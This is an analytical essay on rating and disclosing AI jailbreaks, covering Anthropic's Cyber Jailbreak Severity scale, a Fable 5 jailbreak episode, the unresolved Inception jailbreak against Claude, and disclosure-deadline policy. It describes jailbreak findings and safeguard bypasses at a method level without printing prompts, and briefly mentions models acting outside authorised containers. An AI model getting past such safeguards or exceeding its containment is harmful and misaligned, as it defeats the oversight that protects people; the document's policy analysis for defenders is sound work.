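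Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak involved only routine defensive work is harder to accept. A few days after the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which included exploit development among the high-risk activities. Defenders routinely write short demonstrations that a bug is real, and these are much less than a finished attack. Still, judged by Anthropic's own list, the exploit code in Amazon's report looks closer to the high-risk activities than to the safety margin.

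Outsiders who looked at the safeguards mostly found them strong. Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the original and updated safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The update was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general verdict to CAISI.

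Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. The fall from 91 to 11 suggests that Fable 5 was much better protected than Opus 4.8, but the count doesn't show whether any of the 11 would have helped an attacker. In late July, with the new classifier in place, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each been broken for under $300.

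So the government and Anthropic may have been answering different questions. The government was concerned about what a jailbreak of Fable 5 could release, while Anthropic tested what this particular jailbreak had released. They had no agreed scale for comparing the answers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drafted such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published it in early July as Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). There will continue to be jailbreaks to rate. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

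A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the rater decides | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
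| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on how skilled a hacker the output can help, so the score is higher if the output speeds up experts than if it only helps beginners. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill at prompting models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that takes a very good prompter three days to operate, but then produces work that would impress a professional hacker, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If most of the "vulnerabilities" a jailbroken model lists are false, the attacker needs the expertise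 that the model was supposed to supply to pick out the real ones.

The rater adds the four scores, and the total sets the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. The written text gives 4 as the top score for capability gain but doesn't give the cut-offs between levels. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a textbook example of SQL injection, a decades-old way of attacking websites, gets CJS-0.

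The second example gets CJS-0 because scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. Without this rule, a jailbreak that produced only material from common tutorials could score high just by being public, easy to use and effective on many topics. The developer's staff would then deal with it before jailbreaks that gave attackers something new.

Staff can use their judgement to raise the level that the sum produces, but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the model has revealed something very dangerous, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software; the developer has no fix in sight; or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other unfixed findings. The rule is presumably meant to stop a company from playing down an embarrassing result. It only partly does so, because the company still chooses the four scores and could dismiss a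 finding by setting the capability gain to zero.

Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it promises to begin deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

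### Log4Shell, and ratings that expire

Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to record their activity. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run commands on other people's servers. Anthropic uses it to show how a severity rating depends on timing.

A jailbreak's severity depends on the baseline, meaning what attackers can already do with widely available tools. Suppose someone jailbroke a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell. If no other tool or model could find the flaw then, the attacker gained a great deal, and the jailbreak was severe. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0, even if the model behaved identically, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The capability gain would be zero, and scoring would stop there.

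A CJS level can therefore go out of date quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. A jailbreak that gave an attacker a large advantage in July may give a much smaller one compared with the tools available in December.

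Ratings can also rise. If a secret technique leaks, its discoverability immediately goes from zero to the maximum. Anthropic's draft doesn't set a date for reassessment. Its ban on lowering a level only makes sense within a single assessment, since the Log4Shell example depends on a later assessment being lower. A published level should carry a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison, because "CJS-3" alone would be nearly useless to someone reading it a year later.

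The moving baseline can also lead developers to underrate gains that build up over time. Suppose ten models are released in turn, each 10% better at finding vulnerabilities than the last, and someone jailbreaks each of them. Each jailbreak offers only a slight gain over the previous model, so each gets a low rating. Yet by the end, the attackers' tools are about 2.6 times as good as they were at the start (1.1¹⁰). Developers could avoid this by also comparing each finding with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier.

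### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Ferreira reported on 10 November 2026 that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for new AI models. The method, previously one company's draft, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy.

That keeps the central idea of CJS. Scope seems to correspond to breadth, and ease of deployment to ease of weaponization. Discoverability isn't among the three headings, so the Forum may have dropped it or merged it into one of them. The biggest change is probably in who supports the method. The Frontier Model Forum has listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic hadn't named Meta or OpenAI among its drafting partners, so the new proposal could add two more of the largest developers.

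It isn't yet clear which members have adopted the system for their own reports, and Forum membership doesn't commit a company to using it. The list also leaves out SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer. Their models still affect the ratings because attackers can use them too. Anthropic's comparison in June, for instance, included the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

### Two findings that change places

JEF and the attacker-gain method can rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders. JEF's standard tests don't cover hacking, so suppose 0DIN applied JEF's formula to a set of cyber tasks and received two reports.

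The first prompt works on every model from five developers and on every task in the set. The models respond with fairly complete explanations of old attacks on outdated software, which free tools already carry out automatically. The second works on only one model and one task. It lets the model reliably find a rare type of vulnerability in widely used software, which no scanner or other model can find. Using it takes skilled prompting, and the finder has told only the developer.

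| | Old attacks, every model | New vulnerabilities, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers affected | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Share of models affected | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Works on other tasks | All | None |
| Quality of output | 80% | 90% |
| **JEF score** | **9.4** | **3.2** |
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| **CJS level** | **CJS-0** | **At least CJS-1; staff could raise it to CJS-4** |

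The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores the first prompt higher on breadth and flexibility. But complete instructions for something any beginner can already do are not very dangerous. CJS instead rates severity by what an attacker gains, and ignores how many companies' models are affected.

The CJS order is better for deciding which jailbreak to block first. But the first prompt still deserves attention, because it gets past five companies' safeguards and might do so on more dangerous tasks. A rating based only on the answers seen so far would not reflect that risk. It would be sensible to try the prompt on harder tasks before accepting its score of zero.

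In the CJS draft, Anthropic refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources" but doesn't say whether they count with their safeguards working or broken. This matters when a dangerous jailbreak works on many models. Suppose five equally capable models all have good safeguards, and a single prompt gets expert-level hacking help from each of them. If one developer's rater compares its model with the other four after the prompt has been used on them, the attacker seems to gain nothing, since the rivals provide the same help. All five developers could then rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The baseline therefore has to exclude anything the same jailbreak unlocks in other models. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the weaker models in its June comparison needed a jailbreak to do what Fable 5 did.

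Independent jailbreaks raise the same question. FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. If a rater includes the jailbroken Gemini in the baseline, Google's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in other companies' models. Those ratings may accurately reflect what attackers can get, but they give developers a poor incentive, since each company's failures would make its competitors' failures look less serious.

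### Who measures the baseline

For now, developers mostly rate the severity of flaws in their own models. Anthropic chose which models to compare with Fable 5, ran the comparison and reported the result while its product was off the market. Based on Anthropic's own evidence, the scale it then helped to write would probably put Amazon's finding at or near the bottom. That evidence could still be correct, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave already object to developers grading flaws in their own models, and a scale on which one score of zero ends the process gives the grader even more power.

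Measuring the baseline is also technically hard. The CSIS guide notes that a model's performance varies with the user's prompts, tools, time and expertise. A developer could therefore understate a gain by testing its own model casually and a rival's carefully. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the member companies called the "baselining challenge" an open question that might benefit from common industry practices.

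The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every Forum member has published a framework with capability thresholds, which trigger more scrutiny or stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. The tests for whether a model has reached a threshold could also show how far it is ahead of other models. However, the document says that thresholds for cyber risks can be difficult to set and evaluate.

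A government institute would be more credible. CAISI has tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic will give government partners early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. The UK's institute has cyber ranges, but once several models can beat a range, it no longer shows which of them is ahead. A government institute might not look independent to everyone either, because in June one part of the US government was deciding on export controls while another was assessing the safeguards.

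Private testers are another possibility. Gray Swan tests each new release on its own benchmarks, whose questions it keeps private, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models. For example, a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards and a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's. These figures measure how often safeguards fail, but a rater would also need to know what the model can do once they have failed, compared with everything else on the market. Nobody seems to publish a regularly updated list comparing capabilities in this way, and without one each CJS rating needs its own round of tests.

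### Whether it makes sense to add the axes

Adding scores on an exponential scale can be justified if the danger of a jailbreak is roughly its capability gain multiplied by the number of tasks it works on, its ease of use and the number of people who can get it. If each extra point on an axis multiplies the danger by a fixed amount, adding points is the same as multiplying these factors, just as 100 × 10 = 1,000 becomes 2 + 1 = 3 when you count the zeros. The separate rule for zero capability gain is consistent with this reading, because zero gain makes the whole product zero, which no sum of points can express.

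The sum is right only if a point is worth the same on every axis, and Anthropic gives no evidence that it is. Suppose, for illustration, that all four axes run from 0 to 4 and that the levels split the total evenly (1 to 4 points for CJS-1, 5 to 8 for CJS-2, and so on). A jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly, but is public, effortless and works on every kind of task, would get 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 points, or CJS-4. The invented jailbreak that finds new vulnerabilities might get 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 points, or CJS-2. Slight help for thousands of attackers might do more harm than expert help for one, but someone should have to make that case. One remedy would be to cap the level by the capability gain, so that a jailbreak with a gain of 1 could never be critical.

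The discoverability axis mixes how hard a technique is to find with whether it is public. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find, and also if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The draft therefore allows a score of zero for a jailbreak that a researcher found in one afternoon and reported privately, even though someone else may find it the next afternoon. Her report could then wait behind others while the technique is still easy to rediscover. If a programme ever tied its payments to CJS levels, she would also earn less than someone who leaked the same jailbreak before reporting it. The axis would work better if it measured only how hard the technique is to find, with a separate note on whether it is public.

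### Whether it carries over to biology

Anthropic wrote CJS for hacking, but its basic comparison with existing models also works in biology. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, then compared it with other companies' models and its own. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, an existing closed model. OpenAI tested a retrained model rather than a jailbreak, but a rater could make the same comparison for a jailbroken model.

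It is much harder to find out what such a result means outside the test. Staff can test a suspected software vulnerability by running the exploit on a spare computer, but they can't do that with a biological weapon. The CSIS guide warns that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory. An attacker also faces physical obstacles that a model's answer doesn't remove. Raters in biology would therefore depend on experts' estimates of what an attacker gains, and those estimates could differ widely.

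Two of the scale's choices would need to change for biology, and the first is its moving baseline. In hacking, the tools that attackers use also help defenders. By the time every scanner could detect Log4Shell, the people running affected servers had both a warning and a patch, so it is reasonable to rate a capability lower once everyone has it. Dangerous biological knowledge has no equivalent patch. If three models already gave real help with a weapon, the rule would class a jailbreak of a fourth as informational because it added nothing to the baseline, although the danger would be as great as ever. Each of the four developers could use the other three as a reason not to hurry. A fixed baseline, such as what a person could do without AI, seems safer for biology.

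CJS also gives its highest scores to jailbreaks that speed up experts. That suits hacking, where beginners already have plenty of ready-made tools. In biology, a jailbreak that makes novices competent may be more worrying, because it would increase the number of people able to do serious harm. Experts are few and can already do much of the work.

### What happened to CVSS

Resilient Cyber's main warning, drawn from the history of software ratings, is that severity scores alone are a poor guide to what to fix. For years US federal agencies and much of the private sector set their deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities by CVSS score. The score measures how bad a vulnerability could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it, whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet or how much its owner depends on it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity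 alone was about as good as choosing at random. CISA has since issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that replaces the CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC).

Other specialists responded by trying to predict attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days, based on more than 1,400 features of the vulnerability and on records of real attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, version 3 lets an organisation cover the same risk with about an eighth of the work that CVSS requires.

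CJS avoids some of the older system's faults because it rates ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how soon somebody might use a jailbreak. But these ratings are a rater's guesses about attackers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises a similar shortcut in research on AI and hacking, where many papers treat a model's success at a task as direct evidence of risk. The paper argues that a risk assessment also has to cover how often the harm would occur and how bad the consequences would be. A jailbreak version of EPSS could estimate how often, but it would need records of which jailbreaks people actually use. Only the developers have those records, in their logs, and they would have to agree on identifiers for jailbreaks before they could combine the records.

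The consequences of a jailbreak depend partly on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber gives the example of the same jailbreak used on a customer-service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's live servers. CJS would rate both uses at the same level. The company that installed the agent could adjust the level for itself, as CVSS users can, but Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't, because most never did with CVSS.

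Resilient Cyber would also like an outside organisation such as OWASP to take over the scale, because companies rating their own models will always invite suspicion. Its author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project, but the argument doesn't depend on choosing OWASP. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't convincingly answer that argument, because all of its listed members develop AI models. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, is separate from any one software company, yet it took many years of use to show that this widely accepted score could lead people to fix the wrong things first.

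## Deciding when and to whom to disclose

Someone who has reported a flaw still has to decide what to do if the developer does nothing. Software researchers usually set a date in advance, often 90 days away, on which they will publish whether or not the flaw is fixed. Programmes that accept jailbreaks rarely allow this. Most let the developer or the buyer decide the timing, and some contracts let a company keep the finder silent indefinitely.

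### Deadlines in software

If the researcher with the invoice bug promises to wait for a patch, the firm can delay it for years without consequence, and its customers won't know that strangers can read their invoices. Setting a date for publishing the bug gives the firm time to write the patch and a reason to do it promptly. If the date passes without a patch, customers at least learn enough to take the server offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this arrangement as a compromise that followed a long dispute between researchers and software makers. Researchers kept quiet for a few months but could still tell other affected companies in private.

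The best length for an embargo depends on how fast makers can write fixes and how soon somebody else will find the same bug. AI has changed both. Anthropic looks for vulnerabilities in other people's software, and in November 2026 it shortened most of its time limits, as Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains:

| Step | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
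|---|---|---|
| Publish a high or critical flaw | After 90 days | After 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Bring in an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't respond | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Release full technical details | 45 days after a patch | 30 days after a patch |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | After 7 days | After 7 days |

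A maintainer has until 31 March to fix a critical flaw reported on 31 December, but only until 31 January to fix one reported a day later.

Anthropic's reason is that a 90-day window made sense only while a bug was likely to stay private for months. Now, if one model can find a bug, the odds are rising that a different model will find it too. As a hypothetical example, if the chance that someone else finds a bug is 5% a month, a 90-day embargo carries a 14% risk of rediscovery (1 − 0.95³). If the chance is 30% a month, the risk over 90 days is 66%, and cutting the embargo to 30 days lowers it to 30%. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is better than 60.

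The burden falls on maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic promises to send a patch or mitigation with each report where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a shared technical standard. The new limits don't apply to bugs that an AI found and no person has reviewed.

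Makers of AI tools may struggle to meet a 30-day deadline. Researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants use other computer systems. According to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, fixes were available for the five vulnerabilities the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately had no fix yet. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or the researchers may have waited for the fixes before going public.

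A deadline also works only if makers believe the finder will keep to it, and Anthropic hasn't always kept to its own. Some high- and critical-severity flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and it is now giving their maintainers another 30 days.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other companies' software and sets no dates for disclosure. Reports are private by default, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, if the maker can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect people or property. It may also report the flaw to a national response team or to CISA without asking the maker.

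This is easier on a maintainer with a difficult bug, but nobody can predict when OpenAI will stop waiting, and the policy states that no one may rely on it. Fixed dates are easier to plan around. OpenAI's list is more useful for deciding when a finder should end an embargo early.

### Embargoes with no end date

0DIN sets a deadline for flaws in applications but not for flaws in models. An application's maker gets up to 120 days, but if 0DIN fails to reach the maker in three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model only after deciding, in its "sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models.

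The calendar flaw would probably fall under the 120-day rule, because it uses a prompt injection to send an email that the user never authorised. A jailbreak of the same assistant could stay secret for years. The broadest jailbreaks are likely to stay secret longest, because several developers have to deal with them before publication and one slow company can delay it.

0DIN publishes sooner if an application maker doesn't respond, but not if a model developer doesn't. It sends the affected company an overview, and the company must opt in to get the full report. A developer that never opts in could remain vulnerable without knowing the details, with no set date for disclosing them to anyone else. A finder who signs a contract for the bounty must also keep the details confidential until 0DIN publishes.

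The weapons-related bounties have even stricter terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote. Anthropic bars participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". They add that these agreements don't clearly allow a finder to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay.

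Both companies reserve a right to publish that they deny these testers. OpenAI may publish a vulnerability if the software maker ignores its report, but a tester may not publish if OpenAI ignores theirs. It is reasonable to keep the prompt and the answers secret, because instructions for a biological weapon are more dangerous than most software bugs and stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt. That danger does not justify hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed and took the company four months to block.

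Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks has different terms, which let finders tell rival developers and publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Outside pressure is probably not the only reason these terms differ from those for biology. Publishing a hacking technique also helps network defenders, whereas there is almost no benefit to publishing a way to get weapons advice. But as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, even the cyber terms set no deadline for Anthropic to agree to publication.

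### Two complaints of silence

xAI sent only an automated reply to the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported by email in October 2025. When he and Gleave described this the following August, a 90-day embargo would have run out at least six months earlier. They named the company, the month and the subject, and kept the prompt to themselves.

xAI may have blocked the jailbreak without responding to the report. The finder can't tell whether it did unless he keeps testing, and he needs to know before he can judge whether publishing is safe.

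The second, newer complaint comes from a security researcher. On 5 December 2026 iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that links to an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, gave his account of seven jailbreaks that he had described in July with collaborators from CERT/CC's parent institute. Two of them worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's November stock market debut, he retried one of them, which he calls Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

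Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, and so far only the researcher has given an account. That account does fit CERT/CC's notice of April 2025, which described two jailbreaks, one of them also called Inception, and listed Claude among the affected services. CERT/CC had told Anthropic about it on 6 March 2025 and received no statement. If this is the same jailbreak, it still worked on Claude about twenty months after Anthropic first heard of it.

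There may be an innocent explanation, since a fix can work on one model and be missing from the next. CERT/CC could easily check the claim by running the original prompts on current versions of Claude and publishing how often they succeed, without printing the prompts.

### The argument for a deadline on jailbreaks

Software's case for deadlines can be restated for jailbreaks as four premises:

1. Without a deadline, some developers will leave a reported jailbreak unfixed.
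2. Attackers will find it for themselves before long, so secrecy protects people only briefly.
3. A developer can do something useful about it within a few months.
4. Once that time has passed, publishing does less harm than waiting.

If all four are true, a finder should set a date and keep to it.

The two complaints support the first premise, though both are one-sided. They also raise a doubt about the remedy. CERT/CC published its notice in 2025, and six of the seven companies it lists as notified, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave it no statement. It says various makers changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, so some may have acted quietly. But if Inception still works on Claude, publication didn't produce a lasting fix. Customers demand a patch when a software firm misses a deadline, but few customers of an AI company will ever notice that a jailbreak exists, so reporters,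 researchers and governments have to apply the pressure.

The speed with which skilled testers succeed supports the second premise. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

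However, finding any jailbreak is easier than finding a particular one. If a model has hundreds, an attacker will probably find a different one, so keeping any one of them secret does little to protect people. Each jailbreak is more valuable in a model that has very few, and may stay hidden for a long time. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. Rediscovery is therefore most likely where secrecy matters least, and a single deadline for every model would be too long for some and too short for others.

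People who oppose deadlines have a good point about the third premise. CNAS argues that a model only approximates the line between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse, and that no amount of training data will put the line in exactly the right place everywhere. If a jailbreak counts as fixed only when no rewording of it works, no jailbreak will ever be fixed, and anyone who waits for a complete fix before publishing will never publish.

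Software deadlines have never required that much, though. The invoicing firm has to remove only the reported bug, even though its program may contain fifty others. A comparable standard for a jailbreak would be that the reported prompt and nearly all rewordings of it fail. If testers try 299 rewordings and none works, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such rewordings succeed, provided the sample resembles what an attacker would write. Developers can move quickly when they have to. Anthropic had its new classifier for the reported Fable 5 technique ready within three weeks of the government's order.

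The fourth premise is the weakest, for three reasons.

Jailbreaks carry over to other models, so if the first developer blocks a prompt in ten days and the finder then publishes it, she exposes every other model on which it works. Coordinators of software flaws address this by choosing a common publication date, but companies can still get different amounts of notice. CERT/CC told five companies about the 2025 jailbreaks on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, which gave them 50, 38 and 17 days respectively. It lists no date for Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the affected services. It would be fairer to count the notice period from the day the last known developer gets the report, although a company that nobody thought to tell would still get no warning.

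Open-weight models cause a different difficulty because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Old software has the same problem, but people who run it usually want the patch, whereas someone who wants weapons advice has good reason to keep the version that gives it. Publishing a jailbreak still adds less risk than this suggests, because a skilled person who has the weights can train the refusals away and doesn't need the prompt. Publication mostly helps people without that skill, and it does serious damage only if the same prompt also works on a closed and more capable model. 0DIN's rule could keep a jailbreak of an open model secret until that model falls out of use, if "mainstream models" includes open ones.

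The third and most serious reason is misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, known as Trim, who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Both cases show that people are ready to use jailbreaks, though neither shows that the jailbreak came from a researcher's publication.

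Publishing a vulnerability does more harm with AI models than with software because the public can do so little with the information. If a researcher publishes a bug in a firm's invoice software, the firm's customers can switch off the server or restrict who logs in. Attackers can use a published jailbreak prompt the same day, but only the developer can block it, and the developer already has the prompt.

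The case for a deadline therefore applies to only some of the information. A finder can set a date for telling the public that a jailbreak exists, how serious it is and how the developer responded. Those facts create most of the pressure on the company, so she doesn't need to release the prompt.

### How much to publish

A report on a jailbreak contains at least five kinds of information, and each carries a different risk.

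Revealing that a jailbreak exists is nearly always safe. People keep breaking models that developers thought were well protected, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that one more prompt works. Revealing the jailbreak's severity is usually safe too, but criminals can learn from a very high rating which model is worth attacking, so the finder may want to withhold the rating until the developer has had a chance to respond.

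Deciding whether to disclose the general method is harder. CERT/CC described each of its two jailbreaks in a few sentences and printed no prompts. The descriptions gave other developers an idea of what to test for, but they may also have helped attackers. A description that was too vague to use in 2023 may now be enough for someone who can ask a capable model to turn it into working prompts. The finder can test her summary by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the prompt to rebuild it in an afternoon with the usual AI tools. In rating severity, CNAS would treat an openly published technique and an openly published prompt as different degrees of spread, which is sensible as long as rebuilding the prompt takes real work.

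Exact prompts are useful to scientists who want to repeat a result and to people who build scanners, but both groups can get them privately. The case for publishing is stronger for a prompt injection, because companies that run assistants can search their incoming mail for the hidden text and filter it out. Publishing the text after most of these companies have updated their software is much like publishing the details of an ordinary bug, and Anthropic's 30-day wait after a patch would be a reasonable rule to follow.

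The outputs matter as evidence but rarely need to be public. The tester can publish the emails sent through the calendar flaw because they contain only made-up contacts. But dangerous instructions are harmful whichever prompt produced them, and they stay harmful after the developer has blocked that prompt. The limits Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose are about right. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, and let researchers describe their work at a high level once there is a fix or a set period has passed.

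A finder who withholds the prompt may worry that someone else will claim the discovery. She can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the prompt and some added random text, which doesn't reveal the prompt. If she later releases the prompt and the random text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she had the prompt when she published the hash.

### Who else should know

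A finder tends to look at one product. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, told Carnegie Mellon University that finders don't check every other maker and integrator for the same structural weakness. CERT/CC does that checking after it gets a report, directly or through FLARE-AI, and can also alert companies that have built the model into their own products. If a flaw clearly affects several companies, a finder who hasn't signed an NDA should usually report it to CERT/CC and the developers at the same time, so that a neutral party chooses the disclosure date.

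Rival developers can also tell each other about jailbreaks and ways to block them, under an agreement the Frontier Model Forum brokered among its member companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the firms it covers, and they want the Forum to publish how much the members use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how soon a member that learns of a jailbreak tells the others, or whether it does. The agreement does let a company pass on a finding that an NDA stops its tester from sharing. But it doesn't cover SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers, and someone who finds a jailbreak has no way to start the process.

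The role of governments in disclosure is the least settled. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Carnegie Mellon University expects CERT/CC and FLARE-AI to be part of that effort, but it describes the federal plans only as better coordination of "AI vulnerability discovery, validation and remediation". That phrase could cover flaws in AI systems, flaws that AI systems find in other software, or both. Anyone who finds a jailbreak should check that the clearinghouse accepts jailbreak reports before relying on it.

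CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants on models from across the industry, rate their severity and authorise publication. The agencies would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Such a process would have helped in June, when officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak within days of the model's release and Anthropic said it had only "verbal evidence". Whoever tells a government about a jailbreak should send the developer the same written evidence at the same time.

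The plan has drawbacks. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a researcher in Berlin or Seoul may hesitate to send it a working attack. Requiring independent researchers to get official approval before publishing would probably conflict with American free-speech law. Developers also have a strong reason to tell the government as little as they can, because a single report led to export controls.

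The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin to enforce it in August 2026. Serious incidents are harms such as a death, grave damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it has caused no such harm, so the duty probably doesn't apply. The AI Office may learn about a dangerous jailbreak only after somebody has used it.

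Outsiders can't easily find out what companies have told governments. In a letter to Anthropic about its models' actions outside their authorised containers, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained that the company hadn't answered whether it had disclosed any such events to a government body, an affected party or the public. The letter concerned incidents inside the company, not reports from outside testers, but a finder who asks whether the developer has informed anyone can expect even less of an answer than Casar's office received.

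### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation make most of these decisions. It would accept jailbreaks all year round, check who the submitters are, and grade each report against one rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and would receive a bounty funded jointly by the developers. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

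The last item may be the most valuable. A company would find it harder to dismiss a table showing, for example, that its median time to fix a serious jailbreak was 140 days and its competitors' was 12 than to dismiss one unhappy researcher. The table would put pressure on the company without releasing any prompts, which makes it a better substitute for the disclosure deadline used in software than publishing the jailbreaks. The figures would need careful interpretation, since a company that invited more testing would also receive more reports.

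The proposal also solves the problem of whom to tell first. At present, who hears about a jailbreak depends on where the finder happened to send it and any agreements she signed. With a clearinghouse, she would submit it once, and developers couldn't choose whether their rivals found out.

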